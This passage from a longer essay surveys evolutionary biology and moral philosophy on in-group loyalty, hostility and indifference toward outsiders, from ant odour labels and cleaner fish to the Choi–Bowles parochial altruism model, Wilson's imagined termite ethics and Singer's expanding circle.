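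By this broader standard, the best candidate for a norm in dolphins may be loyalty to the team. Shark Bay males with strong bonds to their teammates keep females for longer, so loyalty seems to bring rewards that depend on what the other males do. Researchers would still have to show that teammates withhold help from a male who stays away from a fight. If they do, these dolphins have a norm of loyalty that males meet by helping their teammates capture and hold females.

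## Cooperation that is hostile to outsiders

Male dolphins in Shark Bay help their teammates take females from other teams, and ants that dig out a trapped nestmate will bite a trapped stranger. Both the help and the hostility depend on distinguishing group members from outsiders.

### Why cooperation needs a boundary

Suppose each of 26 animals puts one unit of effort into something that benefits the whole group, such as keeping watch, and each contribution produces two units of benefit, shared equally. Each animal gets back two units, a net gain of one. If 26 idle strangers move in, the same benefit is divided among 52 animals. Each contributor then gets back only the one unit it put in, while each stranger gets one unit without contributing. Natural selection would favour the strangers, and the watch-keeping would die out.

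Honeybees face this problem because they store food. *Testing learning as alternative to the blank slate hypothesis* explains that bees from other colonies steal honey, particularly when food is scarce. A small proportion of the workers guard the entrance and bite, drag or sting intruders. Van Schaik and colleagues describe another safeguard, available to animals that know each other, which is to drop a partner that does too little. A guard bee at a busy entrance has no record of how each visitor has behaved.

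The guards can protect the honey by keeping strangers away from it, without destroying the robbers' colony. The threat of exploitation therefore explains why groups exclude outsiders, but does not by itself explain why some groups go out and attack them.

### Personal acquaintance and shared labels

In *What is a society?*, Moffett (2025) distinguishes two ways animals recognise members of their group. In an individual recognition society, such as those of lions and chimpanzees, every member knows every other member. Chimpanzee communities reach just over 200 members at most, probably in part because each chimpanzee has to keep track of all the others. Customs also differ between chimpanzee communities, but chimpanzees don't seem to treat them as signs of membership. A newcomer that keeps catching termites in the style of its old community isn't attacked for it.

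Members of what Moffett calls an anonymous society recognise each other by a shared label. Most social insects use smell, as do two species of mole-rat, and some whales use calls that they learn from their group. Humans use many labels, including language, dress and gesture. !Xõ Bushmen, foragers of southern Africa, could tell that an arrowhead on the ground came from !Xõ "who are not our people". Using a label takes little brainpower, even for an ant, and it allows strangers to cooperate as soon as they meet. It also means that memory no longer limits the size of a group.

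The two methods differ in whether an outsider's behaviour could affect how it is treated. A chimpanzee can recognise particular members of other communities, so it could in principle treat a peaceful neighbour differently from a dangerous one. Ants cannot tell individuals apart beyond broad categories such as caste, so a foreign ant can't get better treatment by behaving well.

### How colony odour works

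An ant's label is a mixture of waxy hydrocarbons on the surface of its body, which probably evolved to stop it drying out and keep off microbes. Colonies of the same species tend to have the same compounds in different proportions. Ants pass the compounds around when they groom each other and share food, which gives the colony a common odour, according to *The Role of Biogenic Amines in Social Insects*. When two ants meet, each compares the other's odour with a template, a stored record of how its own colony smells. If the odour is too different, the ant may open its jaws in threat, bite or use chemical weapons.

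Brandt, van Wilgenburg and colleagues (2009), in *The scent of supercolonies*, showed that changing an ant's odour is enough to make members of its own colony attack it. They synthesised seven hydrocarbons found on Argentine ants, mixed each with odour extracted from the ants' colony mates, coated the inside of a vial with the mixture and shook a live worker in it. They then put the worker in a dish with ten colony mates for five minutes. Across 1,950 tests, colony mates attacked workers treated with any of the seven compounds more often than they attacked control ants. A hydrocarbon that Argentine ants do not naturally carry had no such effect, so the ants were not just reacting to a strange chemical. The response to each compound also varied between colonies, as expected if each colony uses a somewhat different odour label.

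The template can change too. Bey, Luna Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to non-nestmate odors changes the odorant receptor profile*, exposed leaf-cutting ants to foreign odours for three days. Ants exposed to the odour of another species then threatened less when they met it again. For odours from other colonies of their own species, the result depended on which colony the ants came from. The researchers also measured the activity of 435 smell-receptor genes in the antennae of ants from two of the colonies. In unexposed ants, 52 genes differed in activity between the colonies, but only six or seven did after both colonies had been exposed to the same foreign odour. Part of the template may therefore lie in the antennae instead of the brain, though the gene comparison used only about ten ants per treatment.

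Longer contact can make an ant fully accept a foreign colony. Bailly, Rossi and colleagues, in *Tolerance toward foreigners in ants requires chronic exposure for establishment*, placed young clonal raider ants, whose own odour was still faint, in colonies of a different genetic line. Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe* reports that after a month the newcomers smelled like their foster colony and showed no aggression towards it. Once separated from the colony, they became aggressive towards it again within about a week, unless they still met it occasionally. The newcomers also accepted ants of their own genetic line, even when they had been apart since the egg stage. Experience can thus add to the odours an ant tolerates, but does not seem to remove its tolerance for the odour of its own line.

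### Argentine ant supercolonies

An ant society can become enormous because a shared odour puts no limit on its numbers. New queens of the Argentine ant stay in the colony and move with some of the workers to nearby nest sites, so the colony can keep spreading as long as it finds suitable ground and no strong competitor. In and around northern Argentina, colonies span a few hundred metres at most. People have carried these ants to other continents, where they often met little competition.

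One colony, known in California as the Large Supercolony, now stretches about 1,000 kilometres there, 6,000 in Europe and 2,800 in Australia. Moffett's earlier *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant* (2012) reports that it might contain a trillion ants in California alone. Workers moved between these regions join the local workforce after at most a brief inspection.

Near San Diego, the Large Supercolony meets other colonies of the same species along borders a few centimetres wide and kilometres long. For *When supercolonies collide* (2006), the biologist Melissa Thomas collected dead workers every week from short stretches of border. According to Seethaler's *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin* (2006), she estimated from these that fighting around the Lake Hodges colony had killed at least 15 million ants in six months. The estimate is extrapolated from small samples,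 but Moffett also reports more than a million deaths a month between just two of the colonies.

Ants from the same supercolony get along even when they come from opposite ends of it, but ants from neighbouring nests kill each other if the nests belong to different supercolonies. Thomas and colleagues found that attacks were associated with genetic difference. Diet can affect an ant's odour, but van Wilgenburg, Mariotta and Tsutsui (2022), in *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*, found that rival supercolonies still fought when fed the same food. *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony* reports a similar pattern in Japan. In its tests, groups of five ants from different parts of the city of Nara showed no hostility to each other, but were extremely hostile to ants from three other supercolonies.

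This is a problem for Darwin's hope that sympathy would spread as tribes united into nations. A supercolony covers far more ground than any tribe, but its members fight at the border as fiercely as ever. It also doesn't seem to have grown by making peace with former enemies. Thomas and colleagues' findings did not fit the idea that colonies fuse when conditions become easier. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* suggests that the dominant Argentine ant supercolonies of Europe, Japan and California probably came from a single introduction. If so, they are one colony that kept growing, and its members still accept only ants that carry its label.

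The biologist Deborah Gordon argues that supercolonies do not function as units, because the ants gather and share food locally. Moffett replies that the ants do not distinguish one cluster of nests from the next, and that in one study many workers had travelled 40 metres, the furthest the researcher could measure, within three days. Both points can be true. An ant in San Francisco will never feed one in San Diego but would accept it if they met, so the ants tolerate each other over a much larger area than they help each other.

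### Captive workers and murdered queens

Slave-making ants exploit how ants learn their colony's odour. *Polyergus breviceps* workers raid the nests of another species, *Formica altipetens*, and carry off its pupae. An ant learns what its colony smells like early in adult life, so one that emerges from its pupa in the raiders' nest accepts the raiders as its own colony. It then rears their brood, defends their nest and may feed and groom them.

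The captives are unrelated to the ants they work for, so Hamilton's rule gives no reason for them to help. Their behaviour evolved in nests where the ants around a newly hatched worker were nearly always relatives, and the raiders exploit this. Torres and Tsutsui (2016), in *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps*, found that enslaved *Formica* groups were more varied genetically and chemically than free colonies, probably because raiders steal from several nearby colonies, whose workers might otherwise have fought each other.

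Some parasites do not need to raid. The ant *Myrmica karavajevi* has no workers of its own, and its queens live in the nests of a related species. Casacci, Barbero and colleagues (2021), in *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms*, found that the parasite imitates its hosts' chemicals and vibrations, and that the hosts rescue its pupae ahead of their own brood.

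In the most extreme case, reported in November 2025, newly mated queens of *Lasius orientalis* and *Lasius umbratus* take over the colonies of other *Lasius* species by making the workers kill their own mother. Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* describes how they did this in laboratory colonies. The intruder first spends time among the workers and picks up their odour, so they accept her. She then sprays the resident queen with fluid from her abdomen, and the workers attack the queen until she dies. In one colony, this took two sprays and half a day. In another, the intruder sprayed the queen 16 times in 20 hours, and the workers killed and dismembered the queen four days later.

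The fluid is probably formic acid, but the researchers had not yet tested whether the acid alone causes the attack. The lead researcher, Keizo Takasuka, thinks the fluid hides the resident queen's odour. In Live Science's *Nothing but a nightmare*, he says "the individual whom workers most urgently protect turns into a vicious menace". Leaving the killing to the workers may also reduce the intruder's risk of injury, since other parasitic queens have to kill the resident themselves.

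The workers tend whatever smells like a member and attack whatever smells like an enemy, which normally protects the colony. The intruder needs to change only two odours, her own and the queen's. If the workers knew their mother as an individual and cared about her, the spray might not be enough to turn them against her. Loyalty based on a label such as odour is especially easy to redirect, though personal attachment can also be exploited by deception, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo.

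### A model of parochial altruism

People often make sacrifices for their own group while being hostile to outsiders. Economists call this parochial altruism. It is hard to explain because generosity and hostility both leave the individual worse off. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) used a computer simulation to see whether the two traits could have evolved together.

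Each person in the simulation is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant, which gives four types. Altruists make a personal sacrifice to contribute to a benefit that the whole group shares. Tolerant people, unlike parochial ones, gain from peaceful contact, such as trade, with tolerant members of another group. The population has 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation.

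The standard values in the simulation, multiplied by 1,000 to make them easier to read, are a cost of 10 points for each contribution and a benefit of 20 points, divided among the 26 members. Each tolerant person also gets one point from every tolerant member of the other group. Suppose that half of a person's own group are altruists and half of the other group are tolerant. If the groups meet peacefully, the four types receive:

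| Type | Share of group benefit | Cost of contributing | Gain from the other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerant altruist | 10 | −10 | 13 | 13 |
| Parochial non-altruist | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tolerant non-altruist | 10 | 0 | 13 | 23 |

People with higher totals have more children, so in peacetime the parochial altruists do worst and tend to disappear.

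War can reverse this. The probability that two groups meet as enemies is 1 minus the product of their tolerant fractions, or 75 per cent if half of each group is tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, and a hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' fractions of parochial altruists. If these fractions are 50 and 30 per cent, the probability is 20 per cent. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. The group with more fighters either wins or draws. If it wins, the losing group also loses a fraction of its survivors equal to 2.5 times the difference in parochial altruists, which is half of them in this example. Children of the winners then move in to replace the dead.

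A parochial altruist would still leave more descendants by switching to another type, even allowing for the greater risk that the group would then be defeated. The type can spread because the people who gain from parochial altruists' sacrifice tend to be other parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so most parochial altruists who go to war are in groups that have more of their own type than the enemy has.

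Neither parochialism nor altruism does well alone. A parochial person who is not an altruist gives up the benefits of trade but will not fight, so the group gains nothing from the hostility. A tolerant altruist makes sacrifices for the group but wins it no territory.

Over long periods, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists, 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile, and most people were tolerant but not altruistic. In the warlike state, two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could move from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither state had a majority who were both generous to their own group and tolerant of others, the combination we would most want in another species.

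Choi and Bowles think the model could help explain the results of an experiment in Papua New Guinea. People there gave more to members of their own language group. When someone was ungenerous to a member of their group, they punished the offender more severely if the offender came from another group. If human altruism evolved in this way, hostility to outsiders helped produce it.

### Doubts about the model

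One objection is that early humans may not have fought often enough to fit the model. In the model's warlike state, 3.6 per cent of the population die in war in each generation. Choi and Bowles compare this with an estimate, from archaeology and studies of recent foragers, that is more than three times as high. The model would still be plausible if that estimate were roughly three times too high, but the error could be larger. Many recent foragers lived near farmers or colonists, who could have made violence more or less common. A skeleton with an arrowhead in its ribs also doesn't show whether the killer came from outside the victim's group.

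Some of the model's assumptions make it harder for altruism to evolve. For example, people do not choose mates of their own type. Another assumption helps to make war necessary, because a group's size is fixed unless it conquers territory, so a generous and successful group cannot send out more emigrants than a selfish one. Choi and Bowles left out this other way altruism might spread because they wanted to isolate the effect of war. The model therefore shows that war could have favoured altruism, but not that altruism needed war.

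In the model, tolerant altruists never fight, even when another group attacks them. This assumption is also doubtful, because real people may welcome traders and still defend their homes, which would make peaceful groups much harder to conquer. Adding a fifth type to the model, people who fight only in defence, would better test whether generosity and hostility have to go together.

Choi and Bowles acknowledge that there is no evidence for the genes their model assumes, and they note that teaching and experience can redirect or override human hostility to outsiders. So even if the model is right about the distant past, we cannot infer from it how hostile people have to be now.

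### When groups tolerate each other

According to Moffett, chimpanzees usually treat members of other communities as a threat, whereas bonobos treat them as potential friends. The two species are each other's closest relatives, and in both, community members know each other individually. Neither distant ancestry nor the way they recognise members can therefore explain why chimpanzees are so hostile and bonobos are not.

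Other animals tolerate outsiders too. Darwin mentions mixed flocks of rooks, jackdaws and starlings. Some dolphin teams in Shark Bay support each other, though in fights against other teams. Human foragers traded with other groups and relied on them in famines. Choi and Bowles point out that peace also lets people use land that would otherwise lie empty as a buffer between enemies. Friendly groups can get these benefits without merging.

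Gains like these probably make tolerance more likely, but hardship can lead to either tolerance or conflict. Natural disasters and periodic shortages are the most important known correlates of war among foragers, yet famine is also a reason to have friends elsewhere. Which effect wins may depend on how widely the shortage spreads. A neighbour with food to share is valuable when the rains fail in one valley, but if they fail everywhere, the only thing to gain from the neighbour is its land.

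Contact also matters, though its effect depends on what happens during it. Bailly's ants came to accept a foreign colony by living in it. In another experiment, described by the University of Freiburg, researchers made rival ants passive by cutting off their antennae. Ants that had met only these passive rivals were later significantly less aggressive. In Choi and Bowles's model, more migration between groups leads to fewer deaths in war, because it makes the groups more alike and so more evenly matched.

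Groups can stay at peace without any goodwill if they are evenly matched. When nearly everyone in the simulation is a parochial altruist, wars become less common because few groups are much stronger than their neighbours. These groups hold back only because they might not win. If a group lost its fighters to disease, it would soon be in danger from neighbours that had left it alone for generations.

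## Indifference to outsiders and cooperation without concern

Argentine ants at a supercolony border gain from killing, because any enemy worker that survives can fight for the same ground the next day. Army ants kill just as readily, but for food. In the forests of Central and South America, their swarms sweep across the ground, kill the insects and spiders they catch, and carry off the young of other ants. If a cricket could escape and leave an equal weight of meat behind, the ants would lose nothing, and the same is true of a lion hunting a zebra.

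Here, behaviour is *hostile* if its function is to harm outsiders, and *indifferent* if the harm is a side effect of getting something else. Both terms describe the behaviour's function, whatever the animal feels. Even slave-making ants are mostly indifferent by this definition, because they raid for workers and fight only the ants that get in their way.

Hostility and indifference have the same result for the cricket, but the difference between them affects whether two species could come to treat each other better. A hostile animal gives something up whenever it spares a rival, whereas an indifferent one may lose nothing by sparing an outsider, and it gains if the outsider is worth more to it alive.

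### Ants and aphids

Ants often gain more from living aphids than from eating them. Aphids suck sap from plants and excrete much of the sugar as honeydew, which many ants drink. In return, the ants drive off ladybirds and other predators. Some ants also carry aphids to fresh shoots or keep aphid eggs in the nest over winter.

But the ants also control the aphids and eat some of them, much as farmers do with dairy cattle. Some ants bite the wings off aphids that could otherwise fly to another plant, and chemicals that ants leave on the ground can slow the wingless ones. When aphids are plentiful or the ants have another source of sugar, the ants may eat the surplus.

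Whether this is compatibility depends on whose interests we consider. In summer, many aphids reproduce without mating, and their daughters are genetic copies of them. An aphid that the ants eat may leave hundreds of identical sisters under the ants' protection, so its genes benefit even though it dies. Perhaps an aphid cares about nothing, in which case no values conflict. But if animals in the aphids' position wanted to live, or to go elsewhere, the arrangement would conflict with their values, however much their numbers grew.

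Some caterpillars also feed ants in return for protection. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that these caterpillars offer more sugar when few ants are attending them, which attracts more ants. Neither side needs to care about the other to behave this way.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

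The best-studied exchange of this kind is between the cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, and the other reef fish that visit its small territory. These fish, known as clients, let the cleaner pick parasites off their skin. A cleaner has more than 2,000 such interactions a day. But it prefers to eat the mucus that protects the client's skin and scales. Mucus is also easier to find than parasites because it covers the client's whole body. A client often jolts when a cleaner bites it, so researchers count jolts to measure how often cleaners cheat by eating mucus.

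Cleaners do not seem to hold back from cheating out of concern for their clients. When researchers anaesthetised clients so they could not react, cleaners scraped them indiscriminately. Clients that are awake can deter cheating. Large "visitors", which can reach several cleaners, swim off and try another one next time. Small "residents", which have access to only one cleaner, chase it. Predators could eat the cleaner, and cleaners bite them less.

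In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2005) tested whether leaving and chasing change a cleaner's behaviour. They replaced the client with a plastic plate on a lever, mucus with prawn, and parasites with a less tasty mixture containing fish flakes. Given seven pieces of each, 24 cleaners chose prawn for 91 per cent of their first seven bites. The researchers then divided the fish into three groups of eight. Whenever a cleaner ate prawn, they pulled the plate away in one group, chased the cleaner with it in another, and kept it still in the third.

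After only six training sessions, cleaners in the first two groups ate significantly less prawn than before, even though the plate no longer reacted. Those in the third group now ate nothing but prawn until it ran out. The cleaners probably learned so quickly because clients teach them the same lesson every day on the reef.

Cleaner fish sometimes work in pairs, a large male with a smaller female. If the female bites a client and the client leaves, the male loses a meal too, and he often chases her. In *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (2010), Raihani, Grutter and Bshary studied this in eight pairs, using a plate of food that they removed as soon as either fish ate prawn. Males chased females more often when the female had caused the removal. When the plate came back a minute later, females that had been chased were less likely to eat prawn, and the males got more food.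 If a partition had prevented the chase, the females ate prawn as often as before and the males got no more food.

The male benefits from punishing the female, and so does the client, the main victim. Raihani and colleagues suggest that such self-interested punishment may have been a step towards the human kind, in which bystanders punish offences that do not harm them. The male's punishment falls well short of a norm as Powell defines one, because he acts alone and his own meal is at stake. It is also unclear what he responds to. *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* reports that males punished cheating females whether or not the males could see them, so the males may have been reacting to something else in the female's behaviour.

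### When the weaker party cannot leave

Johnstone and Bshary (2008), in *Mutualism, market effects and partner control*, modelled how the power to leave protects a client that cannot retaliate. If a visit lasts for time *t* and the cleaner bites at rate *x*, the payoffs are:

- client: 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*k*) − *xt*
- cleaner: 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*k*) + *cxt*

The first part is the benefit of removing parasites, which is the same for both fish. It grows more slowly as the visit goes on, at a pace set by *k*. Biting reduces the client's payoff by *xt* and increases the cleaner's by *c* times as much. The client leaves when it could do better by looking for another cleaner, so a cleaner that bites more has shorter visits.

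Suppose, using invented numbers, that a client arrives every ten minutes and stays for up to ten. Each minute of cleaning gives both fish one point, while each minute of biting gives the cleaner two points and takes one from the client. For simplicity, assume the cleaner either only cleans or only bites during a visit.

| Client's position | Cleaner's points if honest | Cleaner's points if it bites | Client's points if the cleaner does what pays best |
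|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves after one minute of biting | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Needs six minutes to get away | 10 | 12 | −6 |
| Cannot leave | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Cannot leave, but chases the cleaner, costing it 1.5 points per minute of biting | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Leaves after one minute, but another client is always waiting | 10 | 20 | −1 |

The cleaner has the same preferences in every row. It treats the client well in the first row because biting would lose it eight points, and badly in the third because biting gains it ten. Biting becomes the better option once escape takes more than five minutes, so cooperation ends before the client is completely trapped. Johnstone and Bshary's model has a similar threshold, beyond which nothing limits exploitation. Even below it, a client that has trouble getting away can end up worse off than if it had never met the cleaner. Ants that bite off an aphid's wings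 likewise remove one of the few ways it can get out of the arrangement.

The last row shows that leaving is a weak threat when the cleaner can easily replace the client. But Triki and colleagues describe a field experiment in which researchers removed half of the cleaners, leaving more clients for each one that remained, and clients did not jolt more often. One possible reason is that the remaining cleaners were better fed. In laboratory tests, well-fed cleaners cheated real clients less than hungry ones did. In tests with plates, however, well-fed cleaners were more cooperative only when the temptation was low.

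### Honeyguides, fishers and killer whales

Some wild animals cooperate with people on similar terms. The greater honeyguide is an African bird that eats beeswax and bee larvae but has trouble getting into most bees' nests. It calls to honey-hunters and leads them to a nest. The hunters subdue the bees with smoke, open the nest and take the honey, and the bird can feed on the wax they leave. Neither side has to be kind for this to work. Honeyguides lay their eggs in other birds' nests, where the newly hatched chick kills its foster siblings. Some Hadza hunters burn or bury the wax so that the bird stays hungry and keeps guiding.

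*Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* lists seven dolphin populations that fish with people or recently did, five of them in southern Brazil. The dolphins seem to find schools of fish and drive them into the shallows, towards the fishers. The practice has ended in three of the seven populations. Partners who cooperate only for the benefits may stop when those benefits shrink, though the practice could also end for other reasons, such as a decline in dolphin numbers.

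It is harder to tell whether killer whales cooperate with Pacific white-sided dolphins. For *Cooperative foraging between dolphins and fish-eating killer whales* (2025), Fortune, Cheng and colleagues attached cameras and sound recorders to nine salmon-eating killer whales off British Columbia in August 2020 and filmed from a drone. Four of the nine met dolphins, always while hunting or eating. In the drone footage, killer whales turned towards dolphins 102 times, turned away or were in front 18 times, and followed dolphins on 25 dives.

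With dolphins nearby, the whales dived to an average of 35 metres instead of 20, and two of them spent 33 and 40 per cent less time echolocating. Fortune and colleagues suggest that the whales use the dolphins as scouts by listening to their clicks. An adult Chinook salmon is too big for a dolphin to swallow whole, but a killer whale tears it up, and the dolphins can eat the scraps. The dolphins may also be safer from mammal-eating killer whales, which hunt dolphins but tend to avoid the salmon-eating whales.

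Other researchers doubt that the whales gain anything. In Live Science's *Killer whales are teaming up with dolphins on salmon hunts, study finds*, Jared Towers, who led the study of the infanticide near Vancouver Island, says the dolphins are stealing scraps and the whales' longer, quieter dives suggest they are trying to avoid the dolphins. In *The Foe You Know* (2025), Visona‐Kelly and Barrett‐Lennard recorded 42 encounters between killer whales of the same population and dolphins or porpoises, and never saw the killer whales start one. In Hunt's *Some dolphins appear to have orca friends* (2025), Visona-Kelly suggests the whales put up with the dolphins because getting rid of them would take more energy.

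Fortune and colleagues reply that the dolphins hunt actively instead of just waiting for leftovers, and that they saw no aggression or avoidance by the whales. Visona-Kelly and Barrett-Lennard looked at different situations, counting only encounters in which prey did not seem to be the attraction, so they may have missed joint hunts.

Still, the benefit to the whales is unproven. Fortune and colleagues counted nine salmon captures, only two of them with dolphins present, which is too few to show whether dolphins help. The dolphins might also join whales that have already found fish. For now, toleration seems the safer description. The evidence of mutual benefit is somewhat stronger for octopuses and the fish that hunt with them.

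### Conditions for peace without concern

Mutual benefit gives indifferent animals a reason to stay together. Animals can also tolerate each other without mutual benefit, as long as each side would lose more by driving the other away than by putting up with it. Neither arrangement guarantees a fair division. Ants and aphids both gain from living together, for example, but the ants largely decide which aphids live.

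Repeated meetings encourage cooperation, because a partner that expects to need the other again has more to lose by cheating. *L. dimidiatus*, which has a fixed territory, cheats less often than a related cleaner fish, *L. bicolor*, which roves over a large area and may not meet the same client again soon. Even *L. bicolor* cheats less in the core of its range than elsewhere, because it is more likely to meet the same client again there.

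But cooperation can arise without a second meeting. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) models a cleaner and client that meet only once. As the client loses its parasites, it has less reason to put up with being bitten, so the cleaner does best to bite less as the visit goes on. The researchers also filmed both cleaner species and found the same pattern. In visits with at least two jolts, the interval between the first and second was about 38 per cent longer than the time before the first in *L. dimidiatus*, and 88 per cent longer in *L. bicolor*.

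An animal with a choice of partners can leave one that cheats. An animal without that choice may have to harm the cheat instead, as resident clients do. The review *Punishment* gives the standard biological definition, in which the victim harms the cheat at an immediate loss to itself and gains later because the cheat then behaves better. But retaliation can also enforce exploitation. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and *Human and nonhuman norms* notes that they may destroy the whole nest if the owners reject the egg, so the owners may do better to raise the cowbird chick. The ability to harm a partner protects whichever side has it, so an indifferent partner is safe to live with only if the weaker side can do enough harm in return or can leave.

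Cooperation without concern does not protect an outsider that has nothing to offer and no way to resist. A sea lion attacked by killer whales is in that position, and if a humpback intervenes for the sea lion's sake, it must be acting out of concern. People who hope that another intelligent species would have humanlike values are presumably hoping for protection in cases like this.

### Whether exchange can lead to attachment

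An opposing view is that partners who begin by trading favours may come to care about each other. An animal that likes a good partner does not have to keep count of every favour, so affection could evolve as a way to maintain useful relationships. The affection might then last after the partner stops being useful. Van Schaik and colleagues' account of friendship in primates fits this idea, as does the behaviour of the ravens that resumed cooperating sooner when the partner that had cheated them was a friend. Attachment can also cross species, as when people become fond of animals they first kept for work.

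This could well be right about animals that already form bonds. It is less convincing for the exchanges between species described here, because most of the animals involved may be unable to form attachments. Familiarity does not seem to make cleaner fish kinder even to their own species. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* tested established pairs, and its title gives the result. Perhaps a female has more to fear from a strange male, since a familiar one may also lose out if he harms a partner he depends on.

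It would be better evidence of attachment if an animal kept treating another well when the other could neither repay it nor object. Cleaners failed a test like this when they scraped the anaesthetised clients. A fairer test would use a client the cleaner had known for months.

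## Whether reasoning would change the values of bees, termites and unknown minds

A defender of the modern claim can accept all the evidence about drones, dolphins and cleaner fish but reply that none of these animals reasons as people do. If a worker bee could think about what she was doing to her brothers, perhaps she would stop. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick made this reply in June 1872, a year after Darwin imagined people who live like hive-bees and kill their brothers out of duty. Sidgwick was sure that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution" of the population question, meaning more mouths than the hive can feed.

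Darwin replied in his second edition that humans have the intellect Sidgwick had in mind, yet many peoples had dealt with the population question by killing baby girls. He based this on "the habits of many or most savages", a sweeping and contemptuous generalisation, but people in some societies have killed newborns when food was short. Intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee a mild solution. Sidgwick could still say that those people hadn't reasoned for long enough, or had no better choice.

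Frances Power Cobbe was more alarmed by what the bees implied about humans. If conscience depends on the conditions in which a species lives, she wrote, it is only a "provincial prejudice" of this little world, and better-informed people on Mars would smile at it. She feared that the triumph of Darwin's theory would mean the end of human virtue. Darwin hoped that few people held their belief in virtue "on so weak a tenure". He added that Cobbe had overlooked that the bees' instincts evolved for the good of their community.

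In *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, Lillehammer points out that this defence creates a problem for Darwin. If serving the community is enough to justify the bees' behaviour, it also justifies infanticide whenever that serves the community, and Darwin presumably did not want to approve of that. Lillehammer thinks our verdict on the bees should depend on their alternatives. If a colony would starve by feeding its drones through the winter, we might hesitate to condemn the killing. If the colony would do just as well if it kept them alive, the killing causes needless suffering, and we could reasonably call a gentler practice an improvement.

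Whether a bee would consider it an improvement to let her brothers live depends on whether she cares about them. Suppose she works out that the hive has enough honey to feed them without harming the colony. She will then let them live if she cares about them even slightly. If she doesn't care about them at all, her discovery gives her no reason to stop killing them, because killing them doesn't harm the colony either.

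### Wilson's termites

Edward O. Wilson, an entomologist at Harvard, opened his lecture *Comparative Social Theory* (1979) in the voice of a scholar from a termite civilisation. In his account, the scholar's ancestors grew to ten kilograms, evolved larger brains and learned to write in scents. Termite universities now teach the natural sciences, the social sciences and the "termitities", and termite philosophers have refined ethics until they can state its imperatives precisely.

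The philosophers find most of these imperatives self-evident and universal. In their view, termites should love darkness and hold the caste system sacred, and it is equally evil for a worker to reproduce and for anyone to claim personal rights. Termites deeply love the siblings who will breed, but hate them the instant they mate. The sick gladly offer their bodies, because "it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat", and the healthy take joy in cannibalism.

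The speech is fiction, so it can't show that such a species is possible, but it describes a case that a defender of convergence has to rule out. The termites have language, science and a long tradition of moral philosophy, and their reflection has made their values more precise without making them more humane. Wilson even has some termite scholars deny that biology has shaped their ethics, and has the biologists reply that no amount of training could make a termite behave like a human being.

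Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse later turned the fantasy into an argument in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986). They start from what they call epigenetic rules, inherited biases in mental development that make some beliefs and feelings much easier to acquire than others. People reason about right and wrong from the feelings these biases produce. Because the biases come from the particular history of a species, a species with a different history would reason from different feelings. Ruse and Wilson find it easy to conceive of intelligent aliens who consider cannibalism, incest and the killing of parents highly moral. They conclude that no abstract moral principles exist outside the nature of particular species.

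Ruse and Wilson draw some of their evidence from colour words. The Dani people of New Guinea had very few such words before contact with Europeans. In an experiment, one group of Dani volunteers learned invented words for the four hues that most languages name (blue, green, yellow and red), while another group learned words for colours in between. The first group learned about twice as fast. Ruse and Wilson's moral example is incest. Children who grow up in close contact until the age of about six rarely feel strong sexual attraction to each other later, even if they are unrelated, as in Israeli kibbutzim. Ruse and Wilson regard the taboo on sibling incest as a cultural reinforcement of this inherited aversion.

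This evidence suggests that biology makes some ideas easier to learn, but the argument depends on biology making some ideas impossible to learn. The second group of Dani volunteers still learned, only more slowly. Similarly, an inherited bias might delay a reasoning species in reaching an idea, such as the equal worth of strangers, without permanently preventing it from doing so.

In the 1979 lecture, Wilson also considered the hypothesis that only one route leads to civilisation, which would rule out civilised termites. Under this hypothesis, a civilised species must communicate by sight and sound, have a body large enough to carry a brain of at least ten billion neurons, and have the social life of a mammal rather than an insect. All civilisations would then be roughly humanlike, and studying how they evolve might even reveal a universal ethics. Wilson very much doubted the hypothesis but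 thought it worth exploring.

If many routes lead to civilisation, Wilson expected each civilised species to have innate moral leanings of its own. Culture could not escape these leanings entirely. A custom that led to celibacy or self-destruction, for example, would favour any genetic tendency to resist it. As he put it, "The genes hold culture on a leash". They constrain facial expressions tightly, and art and dress loosely. The important question for the modern claim is how tightly they constrain concern about outsiders.

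### Singer's expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that reasoning can take a species a long way from its evolved sympathies. His argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) runs roughly as follows:

1. A social animal that can talk has to defend its conduct to others, and "it benefits me" will not persuade them.
2. It therefore has to give reasons that it would also accept if the positions were reversed.
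3. An animal that can reason in this way can follow an argument further than its genes benefit from.
4. From an impartial point of view, its own group is only one group among many, just as it is only one individual among many.
5. It therefore has no good reason to give less weight to the interests of outsiders, and its concern should widen to include every creature that has interests.

The third step takes the argument beyond the evolution of sympathy. Singer accepts that the capacity to reason evolved for ordinary biological reasons, but in a passage that Lillehammer quotes, he says that it brings the possibility of "following objective standards of argument", whatever the effect on our genes. For example, people who learned to count because it was useful could go on to prove theorems that did not help anyone survive.

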